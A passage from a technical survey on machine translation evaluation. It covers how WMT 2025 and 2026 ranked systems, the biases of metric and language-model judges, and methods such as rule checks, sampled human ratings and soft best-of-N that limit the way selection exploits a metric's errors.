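Rating all 60 systems by hand would have cost too much, so in 2025 the organisers used AutoRank to choose about 18 machine systems per language pair for human rating. They took the eight best open systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, then filled the remaining places in order of AutoRank. For the other 9 to 25 systems per pair, the automatic ranking was the official result.

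Using AutoRank to choose which systems people rate is selection by a learned score, with whole systems as the candidates. The human ratings expose errors when AutoRank overrates a system, but not when it underrates one so badly that the system is left out of the human evaluation.

In the Egyptian Arabic ratings, Command A had the 15th-best AutoRank of the 18 rated systems, yet people placed it second. Across all 18, the rank correlation between AutoRank and the human scores was about −0.27, slightly worse than chance. A good translator into Egyptian Arabic may well have been among the 19 systems that nobody rated.

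For English–Icelandic the same correlation was about 0.95, and Shy's fall from first to fourth was one of the larger disagreements. Human scores for the rated systems ranged from 10.5 to 77.6, and metrics can usually detect differences that large. AutoRank was therefore a reasonable way to discard very weak systems in a language where the metrics worked well, but it was much less suitable for choosing a winner, or for a task that depended on something the metrics barely measured.

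### New rules and new methods in 2026

The organisers changed the rules for the next competition. Kocmi (2026) promised "no downsampling using automatic metrics" in the announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task*. Under the published rules (WMT, 2026), people would rate every entry except obviously broken ones, and there would be no preliminary ranking by metrics.

To keep costs down, the organisers planned to decide during the evaluation which systems needed more ratings. WMT (2026) explains on the page for another task that, with this dynamic sampling, raters see less and less of the weaker systems. Because the choice of what to rate depends on earlier human ratings, a system that people like can no longer drop out because of a low metric score. However, a few unlucky early ratings could still leave a good system with too few later ones.

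Raters also assess several translations of the same text at once, a contrastive protocol set out in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). A strict rater then lowers the scores of all the systems being compared, which should make small differences between them easier to detect.

Human references also have a smaller role, and many language pairs were to have none. Where references exist, WMT (2026) describes them as machine translations that people have edited, or that a program has selected and reviewed. A metric that compares outputs with such a reference may favour systems similar to the one that produced the reference, so an automatic ranking like AutoRank would have been harder to defend in 2026 than in 2025.

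Entrants have moved from fixed metrics towards language models that generate, criticise and choose translations. The University of Amsterdam's 2025 entry, UvA-MT, listed no selection step. Its successor, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, asks the model for a translation and then, in the same conversation, for a better one. The judges that compare the candidates are instructed to ignore order and length, which are known to bias language-model judges, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore length.

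The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists several entries built from multiple models or agents. These include Wayfinder, which combines an ensemble with a check of the finished translation, and Lumen, which relies on "quality-aware training". Linlong Xu, who described Algharb in 2025, co-authored both.

Developers also increasingly report their progress through language-model judges. *Hy-MT3*, from Tencent's Hunyuan team, uses a rubric-based judge both to measure progress and to guide development. On texts from the 2026 competition, this judge gave the team's largest new model 85.6, compared with 73.0 for its predecessor. GEMBA, run with a different underlying model, gave them 81.1 and 75.4. The gain is more than twice as large on the team's own score. That is consistent with an inflated rubric score but doesn't prove it, because the two scales may not be comparable.

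In the same evaluation, a judge may have favoured its own translations. The rubric score averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model, with its reasoning mode on, had the best average rubric score of any system tested. On GEMBA, which used a judge from OpenAI, it came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The differences on GEMBA were small, less than 0.6 points out of 100.

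In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a judge ranked the 2026 entries. Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 came near the top, but machine translations that people had edited came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. Edited machine output may simply be more polished than a first human draft. Alternatively, a judge that works without a reference may favour text that stays close to the structure of the source, as machine translation tends to, and penalise the freer choices of a human translator. *FACET* leaves the question to the human ratings. If the second explanation is right, developers who select outputs with such a judge will push their systems towards literal translations.

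## Checks from outside the selecting metric

A customer's text has no reference translation, so independent evidence about the selected translations has to come from a test set with references, other machine translations, simple rules or a small number of human ratings. Some of these checks can stop a bad translation before the customer sees it, while others only show afterwards how often selection went wrong.

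### References on a held-out test set

A held-out test set is a collection of texts that the developer keeps out of training and tuning. If it includes human translations, the developer can run selection as usual, without using them, and then score the selected outputs and the greedy ones against them with a reference-based metric. If that metric is accurate enough, this audit can show before release that a selecting metric or a pool size makes translations worse on average. It can't prevent a bad choice for a customer's sentence.

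WMT runs a yearly competition for metrics alongside the one for translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares metrics with human ratings in 14 language pairs for which professionals had written references. For whole systems, the table gives soft pairwise accuracy, the measure of agreement with raters also used to test MintAdjust. For single segments, it gives how often the metric and the rater agreed when comparing two translations of the same text, either on which was better or that they were equally good.

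| Metric | Systems, no reference | Systems, with reference | Segments, no reference | Segments, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.539 |
| TASER (prompts OpenAI's o3) | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| CometKiwi / COMET-22 | 0.526 | 0.709 | 0.484 | 0.539 |

CometKiwi and COMET-22 are separate metrics trained on the same human ratings, so the use of a reference is probably the main difference between them, but not the only one. Using a reference helped in every comparison, but the choice of metric mattered more for ranking systems, where GPT-4.1 reached 0.849 without a reference.

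For single segments, the metrics without references did badly. The organisers included a control metric that uses only the translation, so it can reward good style but can't detect a change of meaning. It scored 0.494, slightly above both CometKiwi and GPT-4.1 (0.489). The simple overlap metric chrF, which uses the reference, reached 0.554. A reference therefore helps most in comparing translations of the same text, which selection has to do without a reference. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the result, but they point out that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more varied languages.

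They also repeated the system-level comparison on a selected set of systems, to examine how systems that optimise for metrics affect the result. For MetricX, the advantage of using a reference fell from 0.046 to 0.002. This suggests that the reference had mainly protected MetricX against systems tuned to score well, which is the protection an audit of selection needs. But the gap between COMET-22 and CometKiwi grew slightly, so the pattern doesn't hold for all metrics.

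By 2026 the best judges could beat the older metrics without a reference. *Hy-MT3* reprints results for eight language pairs from that year's metrics competition. At the system level, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 without references, COMET-22 scored 0.862 with them, and CometKiwi scored 0.724 without them. The order was the same for single segments, at 0.736, 0.610 and 0.426 on a new correlation measure that can't be compared with the 2025 figures. Part of the change may come from the references, because WMT used edited or selected machine translations in 2026, whereas professionals had written the 2025 references from scratch.

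Researchers disagree about how much the quality of a reference matters. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that low-quality human references made metrics much less reliable in the 2023 competition, but that reference quality made very little difference in 2020. A reference can also be worse than the outputs it is meant to check. In the 2026 human ratings, machine translations edited by people came eighth when the ratings were averaged over segments, behind six of the competing systems. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference may penalise a translation for improving on it.

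A good reference doesn't remove errors that related metrics share, either. In the 2022 experiments with QE reranking, COMET used references and still scored the selected translations higher than beam search outputs, but professional translators rated the selected translations lower. An audit is more convincing when its metric comes from a different family than the selecting metric, and when a few human ratings confirm the result.

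### Machine translations as references

When no human reference exists, a developer can use a machine translation as a pseudo-reference. MBR decoding uses the other candidates in the pool as pseudo-references. Kanojia and colleagues provided machine-translated pseudo-references for 16 language pairs in the 2026 competition. Ten of those pairs had no human references.

Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five different prompts, which gave about 80,000 candidates. Three QE metrics scored them, and a program kept one translation per document as the pseudo-reference. This is best-of-N selection, and here too it chose some bad outputs that scored well. The first version of the program chose the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were correct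 Indonesian misidentified as Malay, and the other 145 were real errors. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

The researchers also tried selecting by agreement. For each document, they took the three top-ranked candidates and kept the one most similar to the other two, according to COMET. This left 87 translations flagged as in the wrong language.

A short calculation shows why agreement can't be relied on to remove such errors. Suppose that k of n candidates share an error and the rest are correct. Two candidates from the same group have similarity a, and two from different groups have a lower similarity b. A flawed candidate is then compared with k − 1 flawed ones and n − k correct ones, and a correct candidate with k flawed ones and n − k − 1 correct ones. The flawed candidate's average similarity exceeds the correct one's by

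(2k − n)(a − b) / (n − 1).

The language with more candidates gets the higher average score. Suppose two of three candidates are in Russian and one is in Kazakh, and the comparison metric gives a = 0.85 to a pair in the same language and b = 0.60 to a pair in different languages. Each Russian candidate then averages 0.725, and the Kazakh one 0.60. A metric that distinguished the two languages more sharply would increase a − b and make the Russian translations win by more. More samples from the same generator wouldn't help if it writes Russian instead of Kazakh more than half the time. Candidates from other models might help, but only if those models make different errors.

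So agreement can prevent the choice of an isolated bad candidate, but it gives no warning when most of the pool is wrong.

Kanojia and colleagues corrected the language errors with a rule and used MetricX as the main score in the final version. They entered the resulting pseudo-references in the translation competition, where people rated them independently of the researchers. The results depended heavily on which model produced the chosen candidate.

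| Chosen candidate came from | Segments | Pseudo-references (0–100) | Gap to six of the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | from 2.1 points behind to 0.9 ahead |
| An open model | 2,541 | 65.2 | 14.4 to 17.3 points behind |

The segments in the second row were not harder to translate, since Gemini's entry in the competition scored 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second. Its average over both was about 82.7, compared with 75.9 for the pseudo-references. Always taking Gemini's translation would apparently have been much better than using MetricX to choose among 26 candidates.

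Much of the loss came from two open translation models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT. TranslateGemma's candidates had the best average MetricX score of any model's, but people gave the ones the program chose an average of only 54.1, compared with 79.0 for those chosen from GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for those from Gemini. These averages cover different documents, so the comparison within the same segments is better evidence. The loss was greatest for speech transcripts, where translations from open models scored about 24 points lower. MetricX scored these transcripts one utterance at a time, whereas the raters judged each transcript as a whole. MetricX may have missed mistakes that are visible only in context, though the researchers didn't test this.

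Despite these faults, the pseudo-references worked well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to score 30 systems on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch. The scores' rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human translations. Errors in individual references can largely cancel out when scores are averaged over many segments, as long as the errors don't favour particular systems.

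GPT-5.5 evidently benefited from having supplied 23% of the pseudo-references, since it had the highest chrF score of any system across all language pairs but came only eighth in the human ratings. Selection carries the same risk. If MetricX chooses both the outputs and the pseudo-references, both will tend to contain whatever MetricX overrates, and comparing them can make selection look better than it is. Pseudo-references are therefore most useful for an audit when neither the selecting metric nor the generator under test helped to produce them.

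### Rules for errors a program can detect

Unlike an audit, a rule can run on every candidate before selection, so it can prevent a bad output. Kanojia and colleagues used one for the wrong-language problem. They first converted each candidate's MetricX score to the number of standard deviations by which it was better than its pool's average. They then subtracted 3p if the language identification program assigned the candidate to the wrong language with confidence p, between 0 and 1.

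In one example, the task was to translate an English film dialogue into Kazakh. The candidate that scored best on all three QE metrics was in fluent Russian, so no weighting of the metrics would have rejected it. The program identified the language as wrong with full confidence, and the penalty lowered the candidate's standardised score from 0.82 to −2.18. A Kazakh candidate then had the highest score, 0.71.

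With the penalty, none of the 3,277 selected translations was flagged as being in the wrong language, compared with 162 without it. The penalty worsened the average MetricX score by only about 0.05 points on its 25-point scale, which also shows that MetricX gave little weight to whether a translation was in the right language. Excluding wrong-language candidates worked as well.

Asking a language model to repair the chosen translation was a much less targeted remedy. With the first two prompts, GPT-5.5 left more than 20 documents in the wrong language. A stricter prompt, which named the likely wrong language, left only one real error. But with that prompt GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents when fewer than 5% had the fault, and each rewrite could introduce a new error.

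Rules can cover other errors that a program can recognise:

- **Structure.** QE metrics ignored the formatting codes in web pages and software texts. Only 62.6% of the candidates for such documents had the right number of elements, but every document had at least two that did.
- **Length.** A developer can compare a candidate's length with its source and reject ratios that are very unusual for the language pair. This should catch large omissions and endless repetition, but not a missing "not".
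- **Numbers and links.** A program can check that those in the source also appear in the translation. Some mismatches are harmless, so a penalty is safer than outright rejection.
- **Names.** Correct translations often change the spelling or ending of a name, so this check needs a list of accepted forms.

False alarms usually matter less in selection than elsewhere because the pool contains other candidates. If a rule wrongly removes half of 128 good candidates at random, the expected gain falls from 1.83 units to 1.66 under the bell-curve model with equal variation in quality and error. Even this very poor rule therefore loses only about a tenth of the benefit. False alarms that aren't random are more dangerous. A program that regularly misidentifies Indonesian as Malay may penalise all the good candidates for a text, so that a bad one is selected. If no candidate passes, the developer needs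 a fallback, such as sending the text to a human translator.

Similar rules have helped in training. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a QE metric as the reward for a translation system, and the reward rose while translation quality fell. They reduced the problem by using simple rules to detect incorrect translations and lowering the rewards for those translations. The same rules can be used directly in selection, but the size of the benefit may differ because selection leaves the generator unchanged.

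No such rule would catch the error in the translation where the shop is "open until ten", because the translation is in the right language, has the right length and contains the right number. To find errors like this, a person or a better metric has to compare the translation's meaning with that of the source.

### A small sample of human ratings

In prediction-powered evaluation, people rate a small random sample of texts, and the developer uses the metric's scores on all the texts to make the estimate from that sample more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts the method to comparing translation systems. The same method can compare one system with and without selection.

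Suppose a developer has 4,000 source segments, each with a greedy and a selected translation. Raters score both translations of 400 randomly chosen segments on a scale from 0 to 100. The metric scores all the translations on a similar scale.

| Average gain from selection | 400 rated segments | 3,600 unrated segments |
|---|---|---|
| According to the metric | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| According to the raters | 2.5 | unknown |

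The metric alone would suggest a gain of about 6 points. The combined estimate is

h + λ(m_U − m_L),

where h is the average human gain in the rated sample, and m_U and m_L are the metric's average gains on the unrated and rated segments. The number λ determines how much weight the metric gets. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 2.5 + 0.3 × (6.0 − 6.5) = 2.35 points. The metric had seen a slightly larger gain in the rated segments than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample was a little too favourable, so the method lowers the human figure slightly.

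The metric's exaggeration does no harm because it affects m_U and m_L equally. Since the rated segments are a random sample, the two have the same expected value, and their difference is zero on average. For any fixed λ, the estimate is therefore unbiased, however biased the metric is. The best λ is

λ* = U/(L + U) × Cov(human gain, metric gain) / Var(metric gain),

where L is the number of rated segments and U the number of unrated ones. Apart from the first factor, this is how much the human gain typically rises when the metric's gain rises by one point. If the two are unrelated, λ* is zero and only the human ratings count. In practice the developer has to estimate λ* from the sample.

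The share of human ratings that the method saves, for the same precision, is

U/(L + U) × ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the metric gains. This is small unless the metric is good at predicting differences on single segments. On six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024, the average correlation over all metrics and pairs of systems was between 0.17 and 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% at most. The paper illustrates its measure with a saving of 40%, which would require a correlation of 0.63. Better metrics save more than the average, and MetricX narrowed the range of uncertainty much more than BLEU did.

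If the correlation in the example is 0.25 and the human gain on a single segment has a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate of 2.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.3 points. This excludes both zero gain and the metric's 6 points. Human ratings alone would need about 424 segments for the same precision, only 24 more than with the metric, so most of the benefit comes from having the random sample.

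The selecting metric is probably a poor choice for this calculation. The selected candidates are the ones it scored highest, so its apparent gains include many of its errors and may correlate only weakly with the human gains. The estimate would still be unbiased, but using this metric would save fewer human ratings. A developer can test several metrics on a pilot sample and use the one that correlates most strongly with the human gains.

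Gao, Sicilia and Shi also compared systems using GEMBA's scores alone, without human raters. Intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% for the combined method. They recommend having people rate both systems' translations of the same texts, because using different texts in human-only comparisons raised the variance by 16% to 181%, depending on the data set. They also warn about very small samples. In simulations with only 20 rated segments, the standard test wrongly found a difference up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, stayed close to 5%.

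Individual human ratings are weak evidence too. *Hy-MT3* describes an experiment in which ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between English and Chinese. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. In comparisons between two translations of a text, the average annotator agreed with the experts' final scores only 55% of the time, versus 60% for the team's automatic judge. Averaging over hundreds of segments removes most of this random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference that all raters share, such as one for fluent text when they are in a hurry.

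A random sample reveals harm only after the program has made its choices, although the developer can then use a smaller pool, change the metric or turn selection off. The sample will also contain few examples of rare errors, which raters will find faster among outputs that look suspicious. The developer has to keep those extra ratings out of the average, because the correction works only if the sample is random.

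## The candidate pool and softer selection

A developer can keep the same metric and still reduce the risk that selection exploits its errors. One way is to control how the generator samples candidates and how many it produces. Another is to change the selection rule so that the highest-scoring candidate doesn't automatically win.

### How to sample the candidates

At any step, most of the tokens in a translation model's vocabulary make no sense, but their combined probability can be large. In an example from the 2023 study by Freitag and colleagues, the correct next token had a probability of 19.3%, and only five of the 32,000 tokens reached 2%. The rest added up to 21.4%, so unrestricted sampling would pick one of them about once in five such steps.

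Several sampling methods cut off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, however confident the model is. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. In another example, it took almost 400 tokens to reach 90%. Epsilon sampling drops every token below a fixed probability, here 2%.

The table shows the MQM penalties that raters gave these methods in the same study, which used MBR decoding with BLEURT and 1,024 candidates per sentence. The temperature is 1 unless the table gives another value.

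| Sampling method | BLEURT, English–German | Penalty, English–German | Penalty, English–Chinese | Penalty, German–English | Penalty, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 78.6 | **1.04** | **3.61** | **1.07** | **3.02** |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 79.0 | 1.13 | 3.97 | 1.31 | 3.12 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 79.1 | 1.15 | 4.10 | 1.38 | 3.29 |
| Unrestricted | 78.9 | 1.16 | 4.12 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| Nucleus, temperature 1.5 | 78.9 | 1.25 | 4.09 | 1.22 | 3.57 |
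| Epsilon, temperature 2 | **79.6** | 1.26 | 4.40 | 1.25 | 3.38 |
| Beam search, no selection | 74.4 | 1.36 | 4.77 | 1.43 | 3.61 |

Epsilon sampling at the ordinary temperature had the lowest penalty in every language pair. But in three of the four pairs it had the lowest BLEURT score of the six selection settings, so a developer who chose the sampling method by BLEURT would have rejected it.

The researchers also looked up token probabilities in major errors that the other methods had let through, and in their examples every such error contained at least one token below 2%. One German sentence says that a security service is monitoring the curfew. The translation selected with top-k sampling had a guard watching "the area", whereas the one selected with epsilon sampling mentioned the curfew. The threshold thus uses the generator's low token probabilities to remove candidates that BLEURT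 would overrate. It can't remove an error to which the generator assigns high probability, and the ratings cover only MBR decoding with BLEURT, not QE reranking.

### How many candidates to sample

The first few candidates bring most of the measured gain. The table shows English–Chinese results from Tan and colleagues, who used CometKiwi to select translations. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Generator and metric | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
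|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters: MetricX | 3.10 | 2.52 | 2.31 |
| 7 billion parameters: xCOMET | 73.6 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| 7 billion parameters: BLEU | 35.2 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| 72 billion parameters: MetricX | 2.53 | 2.27 | 2.14 |
| 72 billion parameters: xCOMET | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| 72 billion parameters: BLEU | 40.6 | 40.9 | 40.6 |

With eight candidates, both models already had 60% to 73% of the improvement in MetricX and xCOMET that they showed with 1,024. BLEU also improved up to eight candidates, then slipped back. Averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 candidates, while the neural metrics kept improving. The later gains therefore take the most computation and are the least certain.

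A small pool can also replace a larger model. On several neural metrics, the 14-billion-parameter model with about eight candidates matched a single output from the 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller model used slightly less computation and needed about 28 gigabytes of memory instead of 114.

Selecting from a very large pool can pick out text in the wrong language. In one English–Icelandic example, the generator could hardly write Icelandic, and its single translation of a sentence about prison oversight was mostly nonsense, with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 64 was still nonsense and scored 0.36. The best of 256 contained a long passage in Chinese and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese text conveys much of the source's meaning, which CometKiwi scores highly even in the wrong language. A smaller pool would have avoided the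 Chinese but would not have produced a usable translation.

The useful number of candidates also differs between sentences. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues translated 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German with four small models. For one model, they report that about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest continued to improve. They define a sentence's saturation point as the smallest pool that reaches 95% of the gain between one candidate and 1,024. If selection lowers a sentence's score, a pool of one already meets that condition, so the 60% includes any sentences whose scores got worse.

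They also looked for signs that a sentence would benefit from more candidates. With MBR decoding, the generator's uncertainty about its greedy translation had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with the total gain, but only 0.13 to 0.23 with the number of candidates needed. Once a sentence had eight candidates, their variety best predicted whether expanding the pool to 256 would help.

A developer could use this to spend computation on the sentences that need it. But in the MBR experiments, COMET-22 both selected the translations and measured the gain. When CometKiwi selected them and COMET-22 measured the gain, the correlation between uncertainty and gain fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and even those two metrics are related. Uncertain sentences probably also have the most errors, so some of the predicted gain may come from errors that COMET overrates.

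### Whose diversity?

Researchers often say that MBR decoding benefits from diversity, but the word has two meanings here. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse the diversity of scores. Let u be the rating a person would give a candidate, s_j its score against pseudo-reference j, and s̄ the average of those scores, which MBR decoding uses. Then

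(u − s̄)² = average of (u − s_j)² − average of (s̄ − s_j)².

The left side, averaged over all candidates, is the error of MBR decoding's quality estimates. Kamigaito and colleagues call the first term on the right bias and the second diversity. Diversity here measures how much one candidate's scores vary between pseudo-references or between versions of the metric, not how much the candidates differ from one another.

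More diversity does not necessarily reduce the error, even though it is subtracted from bias, because the two terms are linked. Suppose a candidate's human rating is 0.60 and its scores against three pseudo-references are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The average is 0.70, so the squared error is 0.010, which is a bias of 0.037 minus a diversity of 0.027. If the scores were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, bias and diversity would fall to 0.012 and 0.002, and the error would still be 0.010. Spreading the scores out reduces the error only if it moves their average closer to the human rating. Kamigaito and colleagues describe this trade-off and prove that diversity approaches zero as bias does.

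In their translation experiments, they chose among 64 candidates and varied how many pseudo-references they used and how they sampled them. Greater diversity of scores tended to go with better results. They also averaged the scores of up to eight COMET models that differed only in their random starting values. With 64 pseudo-references, this raised the final COMET score from 85.9 to 86.1 for English–German and from 87.5 to 87.6 for English–Russian. These gains are tiny, and COMET was again used both to select the translations and to evaluate them.

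The other kind of diversity, variety among the candidates, can add better translations to the pool, but also errors that the metric overrates. Suppose a higher temperature makes the quality of ordinary candidates vary 1.5 times as much, but also raises the rate of errors in a blind spot from 0.1% to 0.5%. In the earlier model, where such an error lowers quality by 5 units and is always selected, the higher temperature raises the selected translation's expected quality from 1.15 to 1.65 in a pool of 16. In a pool of 128, it lowers expected quality from 1.01 to −0.67, even though the best translation in the pool is better than before.

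Only the human ratings by Freitag and colleagues measured the combined effect of the two. With 1,024 candidates, raters judged the result worse at a higher temperature. Nobody rated the results from smaller pools, where BLEURT scores were higher at low temperatures. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues attribute gains to varied candidates, but they measured those gains with COMET-22, whose scores would also rise if selection favoured an overrated error.

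### Drawing from the pool instead of taking the maximum

Khalaf and colleagues call over-optimisation "inference-time reward hacking". They study it in terms of a setting, such as N, that controls how strongly selection follows the score. The hacking threshold is the point beyond which raising this setting lowers true quality.

One way to stay near that threshold is soft best-of-N, which works as follows:

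1. Sample N candidates and compute a score r for each.
2. Give each candidate the weight e^(λr), where λ sets the strength of selection.
3. Draw one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N selection. A candidate whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is about 150 times as likely to win at λ = 50, but less than three times as likely at λ = 10.

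Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for tuning λ that needs outputs with both a metric score and a true quality score. It converts the metric scores to percentiles and looks for the λ at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs drawn. If the correlation is positive, stronger selection would help, and if it is negative, selection is too strong. Since quality can have more than one peak as λ changes, the λ it finds isn't guaranteed to be the best.

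Their first test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a reward that was accurate except at the top of its range, where a higher score meant lower quality. When this affected the top 5% of answers, and with about 50 or more candidates, the tuned draw gave about 10% higher quality than taking the maximum. The second test reused the answers of Coste and colleagues, 12,600 per prompt, and scored them with small proxy reward models. Where ordinary selection caused quality to decline, the tuned draw reached the peak and stayed there. For proxies that consistently gave worse answers higher scores, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

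Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which still picks the highest-scoring candidate but draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average. That average is the only setting to tune, and changing it lets a developer adjust the strength of selection smoothly, even between one and two candidates.

### A limit that does not depend on N

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall of best-of-N with a bound on how far its result can lag behind a good comparison strategy. Without constants and a logarithmic factor, and for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

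C/N + ε√N,

where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary outputs. C measures how rare the comparison strategy's outputs are under the generator. If the strategy draws only from the best tenth of the generator's outputs, C is 10.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output, while the second grows because selection concentrates the score's errors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.02, the sum is 0.71 at N = 16, 0.30 at N = 100 and 0.65 at N = 1,024. These sums are worst-case limits on the loss, so the actual loss may be lower, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which it grows with √N.

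The difficulty is that N has two jobs. A larger N finds better candidates and at the same time makes selection more aggressive. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Find a threshold t such that the weights max(0, (r − t)/β) average 1 over the candidates. The number β sets how cautious the method is.
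3. Sample new candidates one by one and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted. If the program accepts none of N new candidates, it returns one more sample without selection.

Candidates that score below the threshold are never selected, and above it the chance of selection rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as before, whereas here the limit is roughly the maximum reward divided by β, however many candidates there are. With the best β, the loss is at most of order ε√C, which is 0.06 in the example, and no method can guarantee a better order.

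On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, accuracy fell as N grew under best-of-N but stayed essentially level under the pessimistic rule. Yu and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, consider the method too conservative. They point out that it struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of generator and reward model.

### Staying close to the other candidates

Instead of drawing at random, a program can add a second criterion to the score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, keep the candidate with the highest value of

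reward + β × average similarity to the pool.

With β = 0, this method is best-of-N selection, and with a very large β, it is MBR decoding. The method measures similarity by converting each answer to a vector that represents its meaning and comparing the vectors' directions.

They also tried penalising candidates that are improbable under the generator, but this rarely beat plain best-of-N. Probability is a poor measure of closeness for long answers, because "I will do it" and "I'll do it", which mean the same thing, can have very different probabilities. But in translation, the tuned reranking that raters liked in 2022 included the generator's log-probability. Probability may be more useful there because translations of one sentence vary less than chatbot answers do.

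Jinnai and colleagues selected from up to 128 chatbot answers with three weak reward models, whose rank correlations with the gold model Eurus were 0.32 to 0.40. In most settings, answers chosen by the combined rule had higher gold scores than those chosen by best-of-N or MBR decoding. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the task and the reward model, so a value tuned for one metric can't simply be reused with another. Like MBR decoding, the method requires computation that grows with N². The researchers collected no human ratings.

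### Penalising what the scorer doesn't know

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unusual answers, based on how badly a small predictor reproduces the reward model's internal representation. This doesn't require comparing candidates with each other, so the computation grows only in proportion to N. The penalty moved the wrong laundry answer from first place among 1,000 to 996th.

On GSM8K, selection with the penalty reached 82.6% accuracy and best-of-N reached 79.3% when each used its best N, so the penalty did more there than protect against sampling too many answers. On BigBench-Hard, which goes beyond mathematics, adding the penalty raised peak accuracy from 17.3% to 18.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.9%.

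The researchers varied the weight of the penalty from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). On GSM8K, accuracy at the largest N was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8, so the weight must be substantial but need not be exact. Accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor learned random features instead of the reward model's own. Larger predictors reproduced the representations more accurately but led to worse selection, probably because they also reproduced those of unusual answers.

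### One pool under every rule

The four translations of the German sentence about the shop illustrate the differences. Their QE scores were 0.86 for A, 0.84 for B, 0.79 for C and 0.88 for D, the mistranslation "open until ten". Their average similarities to the other candidates were, in the same order, 0.76, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.61. Suppose A and B have no MQM penalty, C has 1 point for its stiff wording, and D has 5.

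The last column repeats the calculation with a metric that detects the error and gives D only 0.70. In the example, the familiarity penalty subtracts 0.02 from A and B, 0.04 from C, and 0.01 from D, because D is an ordinary sentence. The pessimistic rule applies the weights directly to the four candidates.

| Selection rule | Chance of returning D when the metric overrates it | Expected penalty when the metric overrates D | Expected penalty when the metric catches D |
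|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest score | 100% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Weighted draw, λ = 50 | 66% | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| Weighted draw, λ = 10 | 35% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.05 | 43% | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Score + 0.2 × similarity | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Score − unfamiliarity | 100% | 5.0 | 0 |

Both kinds of random draw reduce the damage, but in this pool they still do worse than choosing uniformly at random. They still favor higher scores, so the candidate with the highest score always has at least an average chance of being picked. A tuned draw can beat no selection only if the score is right often enough on other sentences.

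The similarity rule does best here because three of the four candidates are correct. If three had been variants of the mistranslation, its extra term would have favoured them. The familiarity penalty fails because nothing about D is unusual. It might have worked much better on the Chinese output in the Icelandic task, which is very unlike the generator's usual attempts, but nobody has tested this.

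### The price of caution

All these methods reduce quality somewhat when the metric is right. In the table, the draw with λ = 10 adds 0.6 penalty points on a pool where ordinary selection picks the best candidate. The similarity term lowers quality when the best translation is unusual, and the familiarity penalty does so when a good output differs from what the generator usually produces. A developer therefore shouldn't apply these methods at full strength to a metric that already selects well.

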